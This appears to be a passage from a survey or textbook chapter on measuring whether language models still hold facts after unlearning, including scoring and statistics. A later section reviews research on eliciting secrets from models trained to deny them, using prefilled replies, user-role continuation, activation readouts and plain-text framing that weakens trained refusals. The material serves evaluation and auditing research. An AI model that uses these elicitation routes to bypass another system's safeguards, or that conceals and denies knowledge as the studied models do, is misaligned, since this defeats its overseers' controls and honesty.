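A tester can also keep the cue and replace the name with an invented one, as in "Maarja Lindvere's first paper thanked her Estonian schoolteachers. She was born in the city of". If the treated model answers Tartu as often for Lindvere as for Varga, the cue explains the answer. If it answers Tartu much more often for Varga, the name must affect the answer. This control needs no second model, but it fails if the cue alone identifies the person, as a detailed description of a celebrity would.

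When even this is impossible, reporting a range is better than leaving out the correction. In the example above, a tester who knew only that the guessing rate lies between 10% and 30% would report a residual recovery between 46% and 29%.

### False cues

A reference model shows how often a cue alone produces the right answer. A false cue tests whether the model follows any hint it gets. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) has the best-developed version of these controls. It studied ordinary recall failures in 16 untreated models with 270 million to 72 billion weights.

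*First-token cueing* is based on research on people who can't quite find a word but produce it when they hear its first sound. The tester writes the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. On three sets of English trivia questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The researchers counted only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would give away the whole of a one-token answer.

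A related score, *extraction strength*, measures how much of a supposedly forgotten answer a model can complete when given its beginning. *GROM* (2026) uses it to evaluate unlearning on TOFU. The score has the same weakness as first-token cueing, because the beginning of an answer may reveal the rest.

If a model is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and told that the answer begins with "P", it might say Paris without knowing the fact. The English cues averaged three to four characters, and longer ones helped more, as one would expect if some of the benefit came from the information in the cue.

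Simple controls don't distinguish recall from suggestion. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, while a neutral opening such as "my answer is" changed it little. So the content of the cue matters, but a model that merely follows hints would also do better with a true hint than with a false one.

Sok and colleagues therefore designed a *crossed-cue control*, which works as follows:

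1. Select the questions for which the model didn't consider the right first token at all likely.
2. Pair questions from the same dataset with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. In each pair, the right token for one question should be about as probable as the right token for the other, by the model's own estimate.
3. Ask each question with its own token and again with its partner's token, which can't begin a correct answer.
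4. Compare how confidently the model continues from each token.

Every token serves once as the true cue and once as the false one. This cancels out the effect of tokens that always lead to the same continuation, such as "Leon", which a model tends to complete as "Leonardo" whatever the question.

If the cue gave only information about the answer, the model should be as confident continuing from "L" for London as from "P" for Paris. Confidence is measured by entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. The table shows results for pairs whose tokens differed in probability by less than a factor of three.

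| Model | Answer changed after true cue | Answer changed after false cue | More confident after true cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models dropped their first answer about as readily for a false cue as for a true one. A change of answer after a hint therefore shows that the model was unsure, but not whether it has stored the fact. However, all four models were more confident after the true cue on clearly more than half of the questions, which suggests that they recognized some answers they had failed to produce.

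The effect is modest. If a model recognized the right start for some questions and was equally likely to prefer either start for the rest, the figures in the last column would mean it recognized between a fifth and a third of them. This may be an overestimate, because a place name that suits a question about the Olympics may not suit the paired question, and the model may be less confident simply because the false start leads to an odd answer. When Sok and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller Llama model with narrower types of answer, such as city instead of place, the preference remained but was slightly weaker.

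They also compared the cue with reasoning, which gives the model no outside information. The cue corrected about 60% of the two Llama models' errors on questions they could also answer correctly in at least one of 16 attempts with written reasoning, but only 27% to 34% of their other errors. Cues therefore work better where there is independent evidence that the model holds the fact, although some of the corrections in the second group may be good guesses.

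An outside auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't use this method, and the model's own confidence is a poor substitute for knowing it. When the researchers had the smaller Llama model start its reply to each question with each of 36 characters and choose among the replies by its own scores, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%. The right answer was among the 36 replies for 64.2% of the questions, but the model usually scored its original wrong answer higher.

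A tester of unlearning can cross hand-written cues in the same way. Suppose the forget set also contains a botanist from the Hungarian city of Szeged. The tester asks for Varga's birthplace once after a mention of Estonian schoolteachers and once after a mention of Hungarian ones, and does the same for the other botanist. A model that says Tartu after the Estonian cue and Szeged after the Hungarian one is following the cue. If it still says Tartu after the Hungarian cue, the answer can't have come from the prompt, which is much stronger evidence of recall than any answer to a true hint. But a model that follows the false cue hasn't necessarily forgotten the fact, because a false statement in the context can lower recall, as the experiments on Gemini's reasoning suggested.

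### Agreeing with a proposed answer

The question "Was Elin Varga born in Tartu?" gives the model the strongest cue. A "yes" is weak evidence that the model has stored Varga's birthplace, because many models will also say yes if the question names Riga instead.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how easily small models give up facts they know. They started with 1,500 questions and, for each of eight models, kept only those it answered correctly in two different wordings. A scripted user then proposed a particular wrong answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model, then asserting the wrong answer confidently, then insisting on it and finally appealing to authority. The models adopted the wrong answer in 52% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

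The weights of Llama 3.2 3B still contained the facts after the model had accepted false answers. It gave the right answer in only 8% of cases when asked again in the same conversation, but in 89% when asked in a new one. The two prompts were worded differently, which could account for part of the gap. In a smaller test with identical wording, the model was right in 16 of 46 cases when it could see the whole conversation, and in 42 of 46 when the conversation contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. A misleading context can thus hide a fact as effectively as an unlearning method, so a tester who has introduced one should start a new conversation before asking the next question.

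Dutta and colleagues also tried to correct models that had adopted a false answer. When the user stated the true answer without evidence, the models gave it in 108 of 115 cases. When the user repeated a false claim but attached a passage supporting the true answer, the models were right in only 24 of 115. The models mostly followed the user's claim, even when the passage contradicted it. Their agreement with a true proposal is therefore weak evidence that they know it, although these models did know the facts.

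Larger models are much firmer about facts they can easily check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with three rounds of pressure to accept a wrong answer. The models gave in during only 1.3% of conversations about common facts and simple clinical ones. On difficult logic puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't.

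Solving a puzzle differs from recalling a fact about a botanist, but the pattern matters for tests of hidden knowledge because a model that has lost a fact is in the same position as one that can't solve the puzzle. Yang and colleagues also tested something closer to a missing fact by asking for exact values of quantities that nobody has measured. Two models never accepted the user's invented value, while one accepted it in 35.6% of conversations. A "yes" is thus least reliable when the model lacks the fact, which is when the tester most needs a reliable answer, and how unreliable it is varies from model to model.

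The two studies disagree about how much wording matters. Yang and colleagues found that emotional appeals and bad arguments added nothing to plain repetition. They varied only the opening of the message and kept the sentence that proposed the wrong answer the same. Dutta and colleagues rewrote the whole message in 12 ways, and their small models adopted the false answer 13 to 29 points less often, on average, than with the original script. A tester should therefore keep the wording of a proposal fixed and change only the proposed answer.

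To score yes-or-no questions, the tester proposes the true answer and several false ones of the same kind, then subtracts the rate of "yes" to the false answers from the rate of "yes" to the true one. In a hypothetical case, a model agrees with 80% of true proposals and 70% of false ones. The 80% alone would overstate the leak, because only 10 points of it depend on whether the proposal is true. A reference model may achieve part of that difference by choosing the more plausible answer.

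Multiple-choice questions avoid the bias towards "yes", but their options can give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, against 25% for random choice. They therefore removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The order of the options can also affect the result. Dutta and colleagues showed one model the same four options in four orders. It picked the right answer in 2 of 18 cases when that answer came first and in 13 of 18 when it came last. A tester should rotate the options and give the reference model the same rotations.

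## Why each kind of question gets its own score

Testing a treated model with all three kinds of question gives three leak rates and three residual recoveries. A paper's summary or a company's release checklist usually has room for one number, and the obvious choice is an average. An invented example shows how much an average can hide.

### One model, three results

Suppose a developer has made a model forget 200 facts, one of which is Elin Varga's birthplace. A tester asks the model for each fact with one direct, one paraphrased and one leading question, which makes 600 prompts, and gives the same prompts to the original model and a reference model. The numbers are invented.

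| | Direct | Paraphrase | Leading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, leak rate | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Treated model, leak rate | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| Reference model, leak rate | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Residual recovery | 2% | 15% | 38% |

Residual recovery leaves out what the reference model can guess. For paraphrases it is (15 − 2) ÷ (88 − 2), or 15%.

The plain mean of the treated model's leak rates is 22%, more than five times the rate for direct questions and less than half the rate under leading context. The overall rate across all prompts also depends on how many of each kind the tester uses. Direct questions are the easiest to write, so a test suite might contain 600 of them, 300 paraphrases and 100 leading contexts. The same model would then leak 24 + 45 + 48 = 117 times in 1,000 prompts, or 12%. With 100 direct questions, 300 paraphrases and 600 leading contexts, the overall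 rate would be 34%. A developer could therefore lower the overall rate by adding direct questions, without changing the model.

Averaging also mixes leaks with guesses. The reference model's mean leak rate is 8%, so a model without the facts would score more than a third of the 22%, nearly all of it from leading contexts. Averaging the three residual recoveries removes the guessing and gives 19%, but that average still doesn't show that the model almost never gives the facts when asked plainly and often does after a hint.

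The direct score shows whether the model still states a fact when asked in one wording, the paraphrase score whether it does so in other wordings, and the leading-context score whether someone who already knows something about the subject can get the rest. A company whose chatbot should stop naming a private person cares mainly about the direct questions that ordinary customers type. The person who asked for the erasure has more reason to look at the paraphrase score, since strangers will ask in their own words. A security team that wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a published model has to expect hints. For this team, a 48% leak rate on leading questions is a failure, and a 22% average across the three scores would make it look much milder.

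The mix of prompts can even change which method looks better. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) tested models that were supposed to forget the Harry Potter books. They sorted their questions by how the replies give the fact away. A direct reply confirms it, an implied one lets the reader infer it, and an indirect one hints at it through related information. Only the direct category comes close to one of the three modes used here. The table shows the leak rates for Llama after treatment with a version of WHP and with Opt-Out, which mostly makes the model refuse.

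| Treatment | Direct | Implied | Indirect | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out | 62.5% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| WHP | 27.5% | 37.5% | 40% | 34% |

The totals match a suite with 40% direct, 40% implied and 20% indirect prompts; plain means would be 39% and 35%. If the suite had contained 20% direct and 40% indirect prompts, Opt-Out would have scored 34.5% and WHP 36.5%, making WHP the worse of the two.

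The separate scores are informative, though some are rough. All the figures are consistent with a suite of 40 direct, 40 implied and 20 indirect prompts, so the indirect rates probably represent four leaks and eight leaks, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on direct questions is much less likely to be chance. The paper's abstract attributes the 62.5% to WHP, but the results list it under Opt-Out. Sinha and colleagues also report a 100% failure rate for RMU on every kind of question, although the reply they print as an example is a string of animal names, which would count as a pass here.

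### What separate scores have revealed

Testing one unlearned model in many ways goes back at least to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024). None of the 17 earlier papers it surveyed had tried other languages or jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), and only four had tried to extract facts by adding text to the prompt. The paper examined the first WHP model, a version of Llama 2. The model's developers had measured its forgetting with a Familiarity score, in which GPT-4 rates how much a model's continuations of Harry Potter passages reflect knowledge of the books. The WHP model scored 77% lower than the original Llama 2 model.

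Lynch and colleagues reported each test separately. Familiarity stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, though Llama 2 was already weak in both languages. It rose when they put the opening lines of the first book or a short summary before the prompt, which is a leading context. On short, direct trivia questions, the WHP model did slightly better than the original. They suspect that Familiarity favours this treatment, because a high score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the treatment had trained the model to avoid. A reader who saw only one of these scores would have concluded either that most of the knowledge was gone (Familiarity) or that nothing had happened (trivia).

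Each category needs its own rate as well as its share of the total. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, studied models that write code. They invented 500 people with addresses, passwords and other private details, and turned questions about them into unfinished Python functions for the models to complete. They called a leak direct if the completed code contained the detail the prompt asked for, and indirect if it contained some other private detail of the same person. These categories describe which detail the model leaked, regardless of how the prompt was worded.

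Unlearning with GA+KL reduced both direct and indirect leaks in the largest CodeQwen model, but it reduced indirect leaks by a smaller proportion. The overall leak rate fell from 26.2% to 5.5%, while the share of leaks that were indirect rose from 55% to 70%. Multiplying shares by rates shows that direct leaks fell from about 12% of prompts to 2%, and indirect leaks from about 14% to 4%. In all 24 combinations of model and method in the study, the share of indirect leaks rose while their rate fell. Gu and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes models more likely to leak private information indirectly, but these rates show that indirect leaks became less common.

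Sometimes all the scores agree. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested whether models that imitate an online community would still react as that community does to an event the models know nothing about. To make the models ignorant of an event, such as the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, they damped the attention heads (small units within the attention part of each layer) most closely tied to it while the model ran. They then checked recall with several kinds of prompt.

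| Kind of prompt | Closest mode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a blank | Direct | 92.3% | 1.3% |
| New description of the event | Paraphrase | 87.6% | 3.2% |
| Indirect or hinting question | Leading context | 91.8% | 4.8% |

For open questions such as "What happened in Bucha in April 2022?", they give no score and say only that the model talked about other things, such as a town in Austria. The third row includes real hints, such as a question giving the town's first letter, and recall still stayed below 5%. Reporting only the average, about 3%, would do little harm here, but readers can tell only because they have the separate scores.

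The rates rise slightly from row to row, much less steeply than in the invented example. The first rate is two correct answers in 150, and Gerard and colleagues give no error margins and no reference model, so the rise may be chance or guessing. Their method leaves every weight unchanged, so the facts are still in the model. By the definitions used here, this is suppression, even though all the scores are low.

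### The case for a single figure

A single score is useful for ranking unlearning methods. Three scores often don't produce a ranking, because one method may do better on direct questions and another under leading context. A program that searches for the best training settings also needs one quantity to improve.

Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, present a new unlearning method and compare it with others using two combined scores. The first score combines three measures of forgetting:

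CFI = 3 ÷ (1/(1 − P) + 1/(1 − O) + 1/T)

P is the probability the model gives the right answer, O is the word overlap between its replies and that answer, and T is a version of the Truth Ratio where higher means more forgetting. The first score, CFI, is a harmonic mean, so one low value pulls it down much further than it would an ordinary average. The second score, BUS, is the harmonic mean of CFI and general usefulness, so a method that causes forgetting by ruining the model scores badly.

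The table gives results for three versions of a Llama model with three billion weights, tested on 400 TOFU questions. Neither combined score includes extraction strength (completing an answer from its beginning).

| Model | Right answer's probability | Word overlap | Extraction strength | BUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.124 | 0.386 | 0.065 | 0.671 |
| AltPO | 0.095 | 0.362 | 0.059 | 0.663 |
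| Cascade | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.178 | 0.662 |

AltPO and Cascade are practically tied, but only AltPO is close to the retrained model in every column. Cascade's replies share almost no words with the right answers, far fewer than those of a model that never saw the facts, yet it completes three times as much of an answer when given the beginning. On Qwen3-4B, Cascade had the best score of all the unlearning methods on both CFI and BUS, but its extraction strength was 0.472, against 0.089 for the retrained model. Leaving extraction out of the formula was a decision not to count this kind of leak.

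The study's test of reworded prompts raises a similar problem. For each fact, Yu and colleagues used the original question, one paraphrase, and three prompts of each of three other kinds: requests for background ("Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa"), questions with the end cut off, and demands to reproduce the answer. They call the cut-off questions clues, but these add no information about the answer, so none of the five kinds is a leading context. The main result is the equally weighted average of the five kinds. When only exact matches with the answer counted, even the original model averaged just 9.27%, which leaves little room to tell treatments apart. The score is probably this low because most TOFU answers are whole sentences and the requests for background don't ask for the fact. NPO scored 0.00% and Cascade 0.10%. By word overlap the order was reversed, and NPO scored 0.268, Cascade 0.043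 and the retrained model 0.304.

Rankings in related fields also depend on the choice of score. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a paper on removing personal details from text, describes a method that ranked first by one measure of leakage and sixth of eight by another.

A worst-case figure is easier to defend than an average. In the invented example, it would be the highest residual recovery, 38%. It suits privacy and security, where one working prompt is enough to expose a fact. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that unlearning has failed if a training example still counts as memorized under at least one definition.

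A model that leaked 33% of the facts under direct questions, 34% under paraphrases and 48% under leading context would average 38%, the same as the model in the example, though only one of them is fit for a customer chatbot. A worst-case figure has drawbacks too. It tends to rise with every kind of prompt a tester adds, so more thorough testing makes a model look worse and studies are hard to compare.

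A ranking can still use one combined score if the separate scores are reported with it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which is about models that process images as well as text, recommends reporting any combined score with its components, its weights and how much the result changes when the weights do. It also says that nobody should present such a score as proof of erasure. Feng and colleagues recommend a table of leakage across different formats, because they found that which method looked best depended on the task.

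### Following each fact through the modes

Three separate scores still don't show whether the same facts leak in each mode. The tester asks for every fact in all three modes, and a fact can leak or pass in each one, so there are eight possible patterns. The counts below are invented and match the treated model's leak rates in the first table.

| Direct | Paraphrase | Leading context | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
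| Leak | Leak | Leak | 5 |
| Leak | Leak | Pass | 1 |
| Leak | Pass | Leak | 1 |
| Leak | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Pass | Leak | Leak | 18 |
| Pass | Leak | Pass | 6 |
| Pass | Pass | Leak | 72 |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 96 |

Of the 200 facts, 104 (52%) leak at least once. The three leak rates alone don't determine this total. It could be as low as 96 (48%), if every fact that leaked under a weaker test also leaked under leading context, or as high as 134 (67%), if no fact leaked in more than one mode. The reference model's answers need to be counted the same way, since it also gets three chances to guess each fact.

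A fact that stays hidden under a leading question can still leak under a question without a hint. Eight facts in the table do this, two of them on the direct question, and a tester who asked only the leading questions would miss all eight. A hint can make recall worse, as longer and more detailed prompts did for the models that Shah, Hu and Le treated with gradient ascent. Sampling also adds chance differences, because a fact that leaks in one reply out of three may happen to leak on the question without a hint and not on the leading one. If the tester draws several replies per prompt, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do, a fact should count as leaked in a mode if any reply reveals it, with the same number of replies in every mode.

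### How certain the scores are

Keeping results fact by fact also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a second unlearning method leaves 80 facts leaking under leading context, compared with 96 for the first method, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18, so the two methods might be equally good.

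But both models answered questions about the same facts. Say that 76 facts leaked from both, 20 only from the first and 4 only from the second. Only the 24 facts on which the models differ carry information about which is better, and the standard error becomes

√(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.024

or 2.4 points. The interval now runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the second method is probably better. This is paired analysis, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such question-by-question differences whenever a study compares models.

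Asking several questions about one fact can make a result look more certain than it is. If the tester writes five paraphrases for each of the 200 facts and 15% of the 1,000 replies leak, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But if a fact's five paraphrases always leak or pass together, the tester really has only 200 observations, and the standard error is 2.5 points. Real data will usually fall in between. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large as those studies usually report when they account for such repetition.

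The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The tester draws 200 facts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all five paraphrases of each, and computes the leak rate. Doing this many times gives a spread of leak rates, which shows how uncertain the measured rate is. Facts about the same person may also need to be resampled together, since a model may remember some of the fictional authors in TOFU much better than others.

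Small differences between low scores can be due to chance. In the invented example, the treated model leaks 8 facts under direct questions and the reference model leaks 4. This 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 3, so the residual recovery of 2% is consistent with no recovery. The 28-point difference under leading context has a margin of about 9, so it can't be due to chance.

Finding no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If each fact leaks with probability p, the probability of seeing no leaks among 200 independent facts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so finding no leaks among 200 facts is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of nearly 1.5%. The calculation assumes the 200 facts are a random sample from a larger set, such as everything the model has learned about a person.

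The upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of facts tested. For the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, the limit is 7.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 facts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for drug trials in which no patient was harmed. It also recommends checking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm.

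If no mode shows a leak, pooling all 600 prompts gives a limit of 0.5% on the leak rate, but this treats the three prompts about each fact as independent and assumes that the modes share one leak rate. If only the 200 direct questions produced no leaks, the limit of 1.5% applies to them alone, and the leak rate under leading context could still be 48%.

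## Models trained to withhold or deny facts

Unlike unlearning, some training leaves the model able to use a fact and only teaches it to refuse, evade or lie when asked for it. A model trained to hide Elin Varga's birthplace might suggest a stop in Tartu to someone who wants to visit the places where she grew up but, when asked directly where she was born, reply that it has no information. Direct questions test whether the model will disclose the fact, so a low leak rate on them is poor evidence about what the weights store.

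### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a secret and deny knowing it:

- *A secret word.* Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, learned to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about one word (gold, moon or flag) and never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
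- *A secret instruction.* A Llama model with 70 billion weights received an ordinary question along with a second instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It learned to follow the coded instruction, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing it.
- *The user's gender.* Gemma 2 learned from 500 questions and answers that fit a user of one gender. One answer gives the daily iron requirement for women, for example. Nothing in the data states the user's gender.

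The training data for each family also included examples of the model declining to reveal its secret. The researchers then checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that require using the secret. The gender models, for example, answered 400 two-option questions on which men and women should choose differently. All three families did about as well as a model without this training that had the secret in its prompt. Such tasks show that a model holds a fact without asking the model to state it, and unlearning tests usually lack this kind of evidence.

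An auditor, a smaller language model, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, knowing what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess for the word, a choice of two for the gender and five guesses for the instruction. A judge scored each of those five guesses by how close it was in meaning to the real instruction, and the best one counted.

The exchanges came from two sets of prompts. *Standard* prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on posture at a desk. A reply may draw on the secret, but the prompts don't ask for it, so they fit none of the three modes. *Direct* prompts try to make the model state the secret. Many add pressure, such as a command or a claim that the game is over, but they give no information about the answer, so they count as direct questions here too.

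With standard prompts, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone, and the gender 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Seeing the best readout of the model's activations for each secret raised its success to 85% for both. One kind of readout, the *logit lens*, shows which words a middle layer would predict if it were the last layer. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that splits activations into features people can describe. Readouts from the same models before they were trained on the secrets did not help with the word or the gender. They helped slightly with the instruction because Llama could already decode some Base64.

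The table shows the auditor's scores, in percent, for the direct prompts.

| What the auditor saw | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Exchange and best activation readout | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Exchange and a reply produced with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Exchange and a reply whose first words the tester wrote | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
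| Exchange and a continuation of the user's side of the conversation | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

For gender, the auditor learned nothing from the models' denials, but when the tester wrote the first words of the reply, the models revealed the secret almost every time. In the last row, the tester had the model write as the user instead of as the assistant. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects its replies as the assistant, and may not carry over to text it writes in another role.

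The results for the instruction are weaker evidence about hidden facts because the coded text is in the prompt. A high score shows that the model decoded the text and revealed it, which it could do without storing the instruction in its weights.

No method worked well for the secret word, and Cywiński and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the model can refuse without retrieving the word, in which case the word isn't in the activations to be read. Second, the training had strongly suppressed the English word, and success rose notably when they combined the last two methods with a request for the word in another language. In an earlier draft, the activation readouts had done far better on the word, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training. The original short, narrow training had left unusually clear traces in the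 activations. Results on models with artificial secrets can therefore make a method look stronger than it is.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that even when a model correctly refuses to state a secret from its prompt, its replies on unrelated topics carry some information about it. *Seamless Deception* (2026) describes a classifier that detects from short stories whether the model that wrote them was concealing knowledge. An auditor could use such a classifier without knowing which fact to ask about, but would need examples from models known to conceal something.

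### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that withhold real facts rather than secrets invented for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

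The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such subjects, asked Qwen3-32B each one five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate replies. They used ten of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To find the right answers, they collected facts from 20 replies per question by GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and that another model judged true.

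A judge model first decided whether a reply was a refusal, defined as giving no factual information. It gave other replies an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether they mentioned, left out or contradicted each fact. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, in percent except for the honesty score. "False claims" is the share of replies that contradict at least one fact.

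| Method | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | False claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | 52.3 | 57.2 | 35.2 | 4.9 |
| First words of the reply written by the tester | 53.4 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 answered trivia questions before the question | 66.1 | 72.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Continuing a plain text | 62.9 | 53.5 | 16.9 | 5.2 |
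| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 82.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Having the model continue a plain text raised its honesty score from 43 to 63 and more than halved the share of replies with false claims. The refusal rate fell from 6.4% to 5.2%, which is within the margins of error, so the gain came almost entirely from replies that had been false. When instructed to be honest, the model mentioned more facts but made false claims nearly as often as it did without the instruction.

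The refusal rate is low because of how the researchers chose the questions. They ranked the 960 questions by scoring a falsehood 0 and a refusal 50, so the lowest-ranked questions were those that drew falsehoods. They expect that if they had picked questions the model always refuses, removing its tendency to refuse would have lifted most of the censorship.

The study counts any contradiction of a listed fact as a lie, whatever caused it. GPT-4.1 mini has a lie rate of 3.9%, although the facts came from its own replies, so a rate of a few percent probably reflects ordinary mistakes or errors by the judge. Some of Qwen's false claims may also be honest errors. Still, when the researchers pooled ten default replies to each question, Qwen mentioned 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, so asking again revealed much of what it seemed to hide.

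The methods also worked on larger models. For DeepSeek-R1, having the model continue a plain text raised its honesty score from 15 to 83, and reduced false claims from 38% to 6% of replies and refusals from 16% to 5%. For Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, the score rose from 27 to 76. But having the model write as the user, which was the most effective method on Cywiński and colleagues' invented secrets, lowered Qwen3-32B's honesty score from 43 to 38. A method that recovers one kind of secret may fail on another, so a tester needs to try several methods.

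### Which modes these methods belong to

Few of these prompts are leading contexts, because few point towards the answer. Most resemble leading contexts only in putting text before the answer.

Casademunt and colleagues wrote the start of Qwen's reply by turning the question into the beginning of a statement, without adding information. This fill-in-the-blank sentence counts as a direct question. The openings that got a model to reveal the user's gender contained only a statement that the secret would follow. Asking for the secret word in another language is a paraphrase. A tester who classified these methods as leading context would wrongly conclude that the model needed a hint rather than just a change of format.

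The 16 trivia questions contained no information about China. The researchers chose only truthful answers to them, which might have encouraged honesty, but honesty also improved notably when they used random, unrelated conversations instead. The researchers suspect that filling the prompt with earlier exchanges weakens the trained refusals, perhaps because the training used mostly single questions. The effect peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

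The plain-text method is harder to classify because it changes several things at once. It drops the chat format, in which the model receives a question and replies as an assistant. Instead, the model receives a text that describes a censored system avoiding the question and then introduces an unbiased system, whose answer the model has to write. The text states none of the facts, but it implies that the official account is wrong. This hint is little help with an open question, such as why the police detained a particular writer, but it could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether an event took place.

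A tester can separate these effects by asking each question with and without the added text, both in the chat format and as plain text. If removing the chat format alone brings out the fact, the model didn't need the added text. If only the added text brings it out, the tester can swap in an invented protest to see how much the text suggests the answer, just as an invented name tests a cue.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, giving ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A tester could likewise compare refusals about Varga with refusals about other botanists. If the model refuses only the questions about her, general caution doesn't explain the refusal.

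### Refusal, lie and ignorance

A reply that doesn't reveal the fact can be a refusal, a lie or an honest statement of ignorance, and the same words can be a lie or honest depending on what the model knows. The table gives four possible replies to "Where was Varga born?"

| Reply | If the weights hold "Tartu" | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that." | Refusal that hides the fact | Refusal with nothing behind it |
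| "I have no information about her." | Lie about its own knowledge | Honest ignorance |
| "She was born in Riga." | Lie or failed recall | Guess or false belief |
| "She was a respected botanist." | Evasion | Perhaps all it can offer |

A judge can assign the row from the reply's words alone, without evidence of what the model knows. Assigning the column requires separate evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a *knowing falsehood* as a statement that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model states the fact once the tester removes an incentive to deny it, or the model has mastered training texts that require it. In one of the paper's tests, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them is lying.

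*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the second kind of evidence. It pressures a model to make a false statement, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. A statement counts as a lie if it conflicts with the unpressured answers, and the model counts as having no belief if those answers are inconsistent with each other. This works when the pressure comes from the prompt. But if a developer has trained the model to deny a fact, the model gives the same denial to a neutral question, and the test would record that denial as its honest belief. A test for hidden facts also has to separate evasion, refusal and lack of belief, which the benchmark reports as a single category.

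If a model has been trained to deny facts, a tester can instead ask it to judge its own replies. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its replies as if another model had written them. It flagged 81% of the false ones and 8% of the true ones, compared with 90% and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini. A model that lacked the facts should not be able to tell them apart, although it might recognize the style of official statements. The framing of the question also matters. When asked directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, a smaller Qwen model said yes for 52% of its true replies and only 21% of its false ones.

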